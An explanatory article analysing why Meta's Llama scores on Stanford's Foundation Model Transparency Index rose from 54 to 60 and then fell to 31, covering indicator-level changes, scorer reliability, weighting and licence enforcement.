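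Meta depends on other people to tell it about misuse. The policy gives an email address for reporting violations and a web form for reporting risky output, which is consistent with Meta's score of one out of three for feedback. The other two points require a developer to summarise the complaints and government inquiries it receives. If Meta learns of a breach, it can terminate the licence, and the user must then delete the model. Klyman calls strict enforcement "near impossible" when people run a model locally.

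One military use of Llama became known through a paper its developers published in June 2024. The six Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a tool they had built on a Llama model to gather and process intelligence. The Japan Times (2024) identifies the model as the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. According to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*, it was Llama-13B, which would normally mean the first generation, and the researchers fine-tuned it on 100,000 military dialogues. Meta said that military use broke its terms, but it could not take the model back. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, raises the same enforcement problem with the ban on military use in Llama 3's policy.

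The rules can still influence people who intend to follow them. Klyman argues that most companies are not bad actors and may follow a clear policy whether or not anyone checks. It is also easier to hold companies to a contract than anonymous individuals. The 700-million-user clause is probably the easiest term to enforce, since a company that large could hardly build a popular product on Llama 2 without Meta finding out.

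## Why did Meta's score rise from 54 to 60, and what does the score measure?

Meta gained seven points and lost one between the 2023 and 2024 editions of the index, although very little about Llama 2 changed. The researchers scored the same model on the same 100 questions both times, and the Llama 2 paper was still the main source. Explanations marked "probably" in the table are inferences from the 2023 scores and from what was public at the time.

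| Indicator | 2023 | 2024 | Why the score changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute usage | 0 | 1 | The report states a total in FLOP, which no developer did in 2023 |
| Compute hardware | 0 | 1 | The scorers accepted the chip count for Meta's whole cluster, public since May 2023 |
| Capabilities description | 0 | 1 | Probably a correction, since the other nine developers all had this point in 2023 |
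| Third-party capabilities evaluation | 0 | 1 | Probably because outsiders had published more tests of Llama 2, such as Stanford's HELM Lite |
| Third-party risks evaluation | 0 | 1 | The scorers cited HELM Lite, although it tests capabilities |
| Model behaviour policy | 0 | 1 | Probably a more generous reading of what Meta had written about its safety training |
| Usage data access protocol | 0 | 1 | Meta stated that people who download the model send it no usage data |
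| Development duration | 1 | 0 | Probably because Meta published GPU-hours but not the elapsed time |

### New information or new credit?

The report marks four disclosures as new. Two of them, on energy usage and additional dependencies, could not raise the score because Meta already had those points in 2023. So only two of the seven gains come from new information. The clearer of these two is the statement about usage data, which earned a point that no developer had in 2023. The indicator covers how outsiders can get data on a model's use, and Meta earned the point by explaining that downloads give it no such data to share.

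The compute total shows that a developer can gain credit while disclosing little new information. Meta's 2024 report supplied the calculation, but anyone could have done it from the GPU-hours Meta published in July 2023. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2025) write in *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the journal version of the first index paper, that they were surprised that no developer stated its compute in FLOP, though several had published enough for an estimate or an upper bound.

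Meta lost the point even though neither the paper nor the standard had changed. The reason is probably the one given in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* for the 2025 index, which covers Llama 4. The scorers withheld the same point that year because Meta had disclosed GPU-hours but not wall-clock time. If they applied that reasoning to Llama 2 in 2024, they were right to withhold the point, and awarding it in 2023 was a mistake.

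Most of the six-point rise came from scorers reading old documents differently and outside researchers testing the model, rather than from Meta itself. Meta's scores for data, data labour, methods and mitigations did not change.

### How Meta slipped to sixth place

Meta ranked first of ten developers in 2023. In 2024 it ranked sixth of 14 despite a higher score, because the average had risen from 37 to 58. Bommasani and colleagues report that the eight developers in both editions gained 19 points on average.

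| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | Change | Same model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | +50 | Yes |
| Hugging Face and partners | 53 | 85 | +32 | No |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | +29 | No |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | +15 | No |
| Stability AI | 47 | 58 | +11 | No |
| Google | 40 | 47 | +7 | No |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | +6 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | +1 | Yes |

The other developers' scores rose mostly because they gave the researchers information they had not published before. The 14 developers made an average of 16.6 new disclosures each, compared with Meta's four, and these disclosures added 14.2 points to the average score. Without those points, the average would be about 44, still about 7 points above the 2023 average. Part of that 7-point difference comes from changes in which companies and models were scored, but Meta's case suggests that part of it comes from points newly awarded for information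 that was already public.

AI21 Labs is the most useful comparison because it also kept the same model. It tripled its score by publishing its first model card (a standard summary of a model's properties) and answering questions about topics such as carbon emissions. Meta could also have disclosed more about Llama 2 without changing the model. Meta started with a higher score, so it had fewer easy points left to gain, but 46 points were still available.

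Meta ranked first in 2023 with a score of only 54 out of 100. In The Decoder's *Foundation Model Transparency Index shows lack of transparency among AI companies*, Rishi Bommasani, who co-leads the index, said, "We shouldn't think of Meta as the goalpost." He wanted developers to aim for 80, 90 or even 100.

### How precise is a score of 60?

In 2023 the two scorers agreed on 85.2% of answers, almost exactly the same rate as in 2024. With only two possible scores, though, people agree fairly often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

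kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The 2023 figure was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This implies that scorers would agree about 55% of the time by chance. By the usual convention, 0.67 counts as substantial agreement, which is respectable for questions like these but still leaves considerable room for disagreement over whether to award a point.

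The researchers scored Llama 2 twice, which provides a second test. Eight of its 100 results changed, most of them without new information from Meta. Gaps of a few points between companies are therefore weak evidence that one is more transparent than another. In 2024, Microsoft finished two points above Meta, IBM four above and Stability AI two below. The 25-point gap between Meta and StarCoder's developers, who came first, is stronger evidence. Seventeen of those points are in the upstream domain, where StarCoder's developers earned all 32 points and Meta earned 15.

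The ranking also depends on the weights. Every question is worth one point, so a subject counts for more if the researchers wrote more questions about it. Data has ten questions and feedback has three. Bommasani and colleagues also publish each developer's percentage on 13 of the larger subjects, and averaging those percentages weights the subjects equally. Meta then scores 62, close to its total of 60. Mistral also scores 62, up from its total of 55, because it did well on subjects with few questions, such as model access and feedback. No set of weights is obviously correct, so it is hard to say which of the two companies was more transparent.

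Yes-or-no scoring causes a different problem. Meta's exact and useful GPU-hour total earned no point for development duration, while its figure of 16,000 chips earned a full point for hardware despite being a poor guide to how Meta trained Llama 2. Several companies also asked the researchers to mark some questions "not applicable" to their business, but the scoring allowed only 0 or 1.

### Points that Meta got cheaply

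The point for an access protocol is meant for developers that explain how outsiders can apply to use the model and how they will handle applications. OpenAI earned it in 2023 with a form, published criteria and an expected wait of four to six weeks. Meta has the point in both editions but states no response time. This probably does little harm, since people can get the weights quite easily, but it does not meet the criterion.

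Meta earned one of the seven points for impact because Hugging Face lists the "Spaces" (small web applications hosted on its site) that use each model. Bommasani and colleagues gave all three open developers the point for this in 2023, but called the listings "a poor proxy" for the number of applications that depend on a model. A company running Llama 2 on its own servers, for example, would not appear in them. The point is also weak evidence of Meta's openness, since Hugging Face compiles the listings.

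Some of the other downstream points are partly due to Microsoft. For each developer, the 2023 scorers looked at one main distribution channel, and for Meta they chose Microsoft's Azure because Meta had named Microsoft its preferred partner. They therefore assessed Azure's terms of service, although someone who downloads Llama 2 and runs it at home doesn't use Azure. The choice of Azure probably explains why the 2024 report cites Azure's privacy terms in its entry on permitted uses. That citation is further evidence that the scorers carried material over from 2023.

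The researchers concede much of this. They warn that companies can treat transparency as a game, and they said in 2024 that they might raise the thresholds in later editions. They argue that the index gives companies concrete targets and gives employees who want more openness something to cite. The 2024 results support that argument, because companies did publish information they had previously withheld, but this isn't a strong reason to read much into Meta's six-point gain.

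### Does the index favour closed models?

Many of the index's questions suit companies that keep their models on their own servers, where they can monitor use. The researchers acknowledged this limitation in AI as Normal Technology's *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?* (2023), when they launched the index.

Open developers scored at least as well as closed ones on downstream questions in both years. In 2023 they averaged 49% on these questions, compared with 43% for closed developers, and had a much larger lead on upstream questions, 53% to 9%. In 2024 the median open developer matched the median closed one downstream and scored 5.5 points higher overall.

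These averages do not show that the questions are fair, because the open developers may just have been more forthcoming. But even on impact, closed developers did little better than Meta in 2024, and no developer earned a point for market sectors, affected individuals, usage reports or geography. Open weights also earned Meta two points elsewhere, for full access to the model and for Spaces.

### The fall to 31

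*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave Meta 31 points, down from 60 in 2024. Of the six companies that have appeared in all three editions, Meta had the highest score in 2023 and the lowest in 2025.

A direct comparison with the 2025 index is risky because that index covers Llama 4 instead of Llama 2, and the researchers rewrote many of the questions. The average score also fell from 58 to about 41, which might mean that the new questions were much harder.

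Much of that fall, however, comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored. Aleph Alpha, Microsoft and StarCoder's developers, all above average in 2024, are missing from the 2025 edition. Among the newcomers, xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from 55 to about 49. Without Meta, the other eight lost only about 3 points on average, though their results varied widely, with IBM gaining 31 and Mistral losing 37. All nine were scored on the same new questions, so those alone are unlikely to explain Meta's 29-point drop.

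Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher when they prepared their own reports and worked with the researchers to improve them. Meta submitted a report in 2025 but Mistral did not, which may explain some of the fall in Mistral's score.

The table lists 17 points that Llama 2 had and Llama 4 did not, sorted by cause using the entries in Meta's 2025 report. It does not fully explain the fall, because many questions have no counterpart in the other edition and Meta also gained points on new ones.

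| Subject | Llama 2 (2024) | Llama 4 (2025) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stages and objectives | 2 | 0 | Meta's submission gave no answer |
| Safety mitigations | 3 | 0 | Meta described them only vaguely |
| Results of risk tests | 1 | 0 | Meta described tests but gave no figures |
| Number of chips | 1 | 0 | Meta gave no count |
| Inputs, outputs, components, size and architecture | 5 | 1 | The researchers merged five questions into one |
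| Versioning and deprecation | 2 | 0 | The researchers merged two questions, and Meta answered half |
| Way to submit feedback | 1 | 0 | The point now also requires a summary of the feedback |
| Reproducible capability tests | 1 | 0 | The point now requires open-source code and the prompts |
| Total compute and energy | 2 | 0 | Meta gave GPU-hours and watts, but not the totals |

Meta lost seven of these 17 points because it supplied less information and eight because the questions changed. The other two are harder to classify. For Llama 4, Meta published 7.38 million GPU-hours and a power draw of 700 watts per chip, which multiply to 5,166 megawatt-hours. The scorers did not award the energy point because watts are not a unit of energy. But the Llama 2 paper also listed GPU-hours and watts, and Meta earned the energy point for that model in both earlier editions.

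An outsider can also still estimate the training compute for Llama 4. Maverick, the larger of the two released models, uses 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token and trained on about 22 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the parameters used per token and the number of training tokens gives 6 × 17 billion × 22 trillion, or roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In these two cases, the score fell much more than the amount of usable information did.

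The loss on mitigations is more serious. For Llama 2, Meta had explained in detail how it trained the chat model to be safer, including the cut-off in its reward formula. For Llama 4, it said only that it used "a range of techniques" and the right level of safety data at each stage. It later added a description of Llama Guard, a separate model that screens prompts and answers, but the scorers were asking about the training of Llama 4 itself. In the sample answer that Stanford CRFM printed beside the question, the developer merely names supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback and says it used no other methods, a standard the Llama 2 paper would easily have met.

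Meta published a breakdown of the training text by language for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. Comparing its scores would not reveal this loss, because the index did not include a question about the breakdown until 2025, and Meta had received no separate point for publishing Llama 2's.

Meta did become more open about one part of its data. It disclosed training Llama 4 partly on public Instagram and Facebook posts and on people's conversations with its Meta AI assistant. It also named its web crawler and explained how site owners can block it. Those answers earned points, but Meta still did not name the public datasets it had used, so an author cannot learn from the report whether their books were included.
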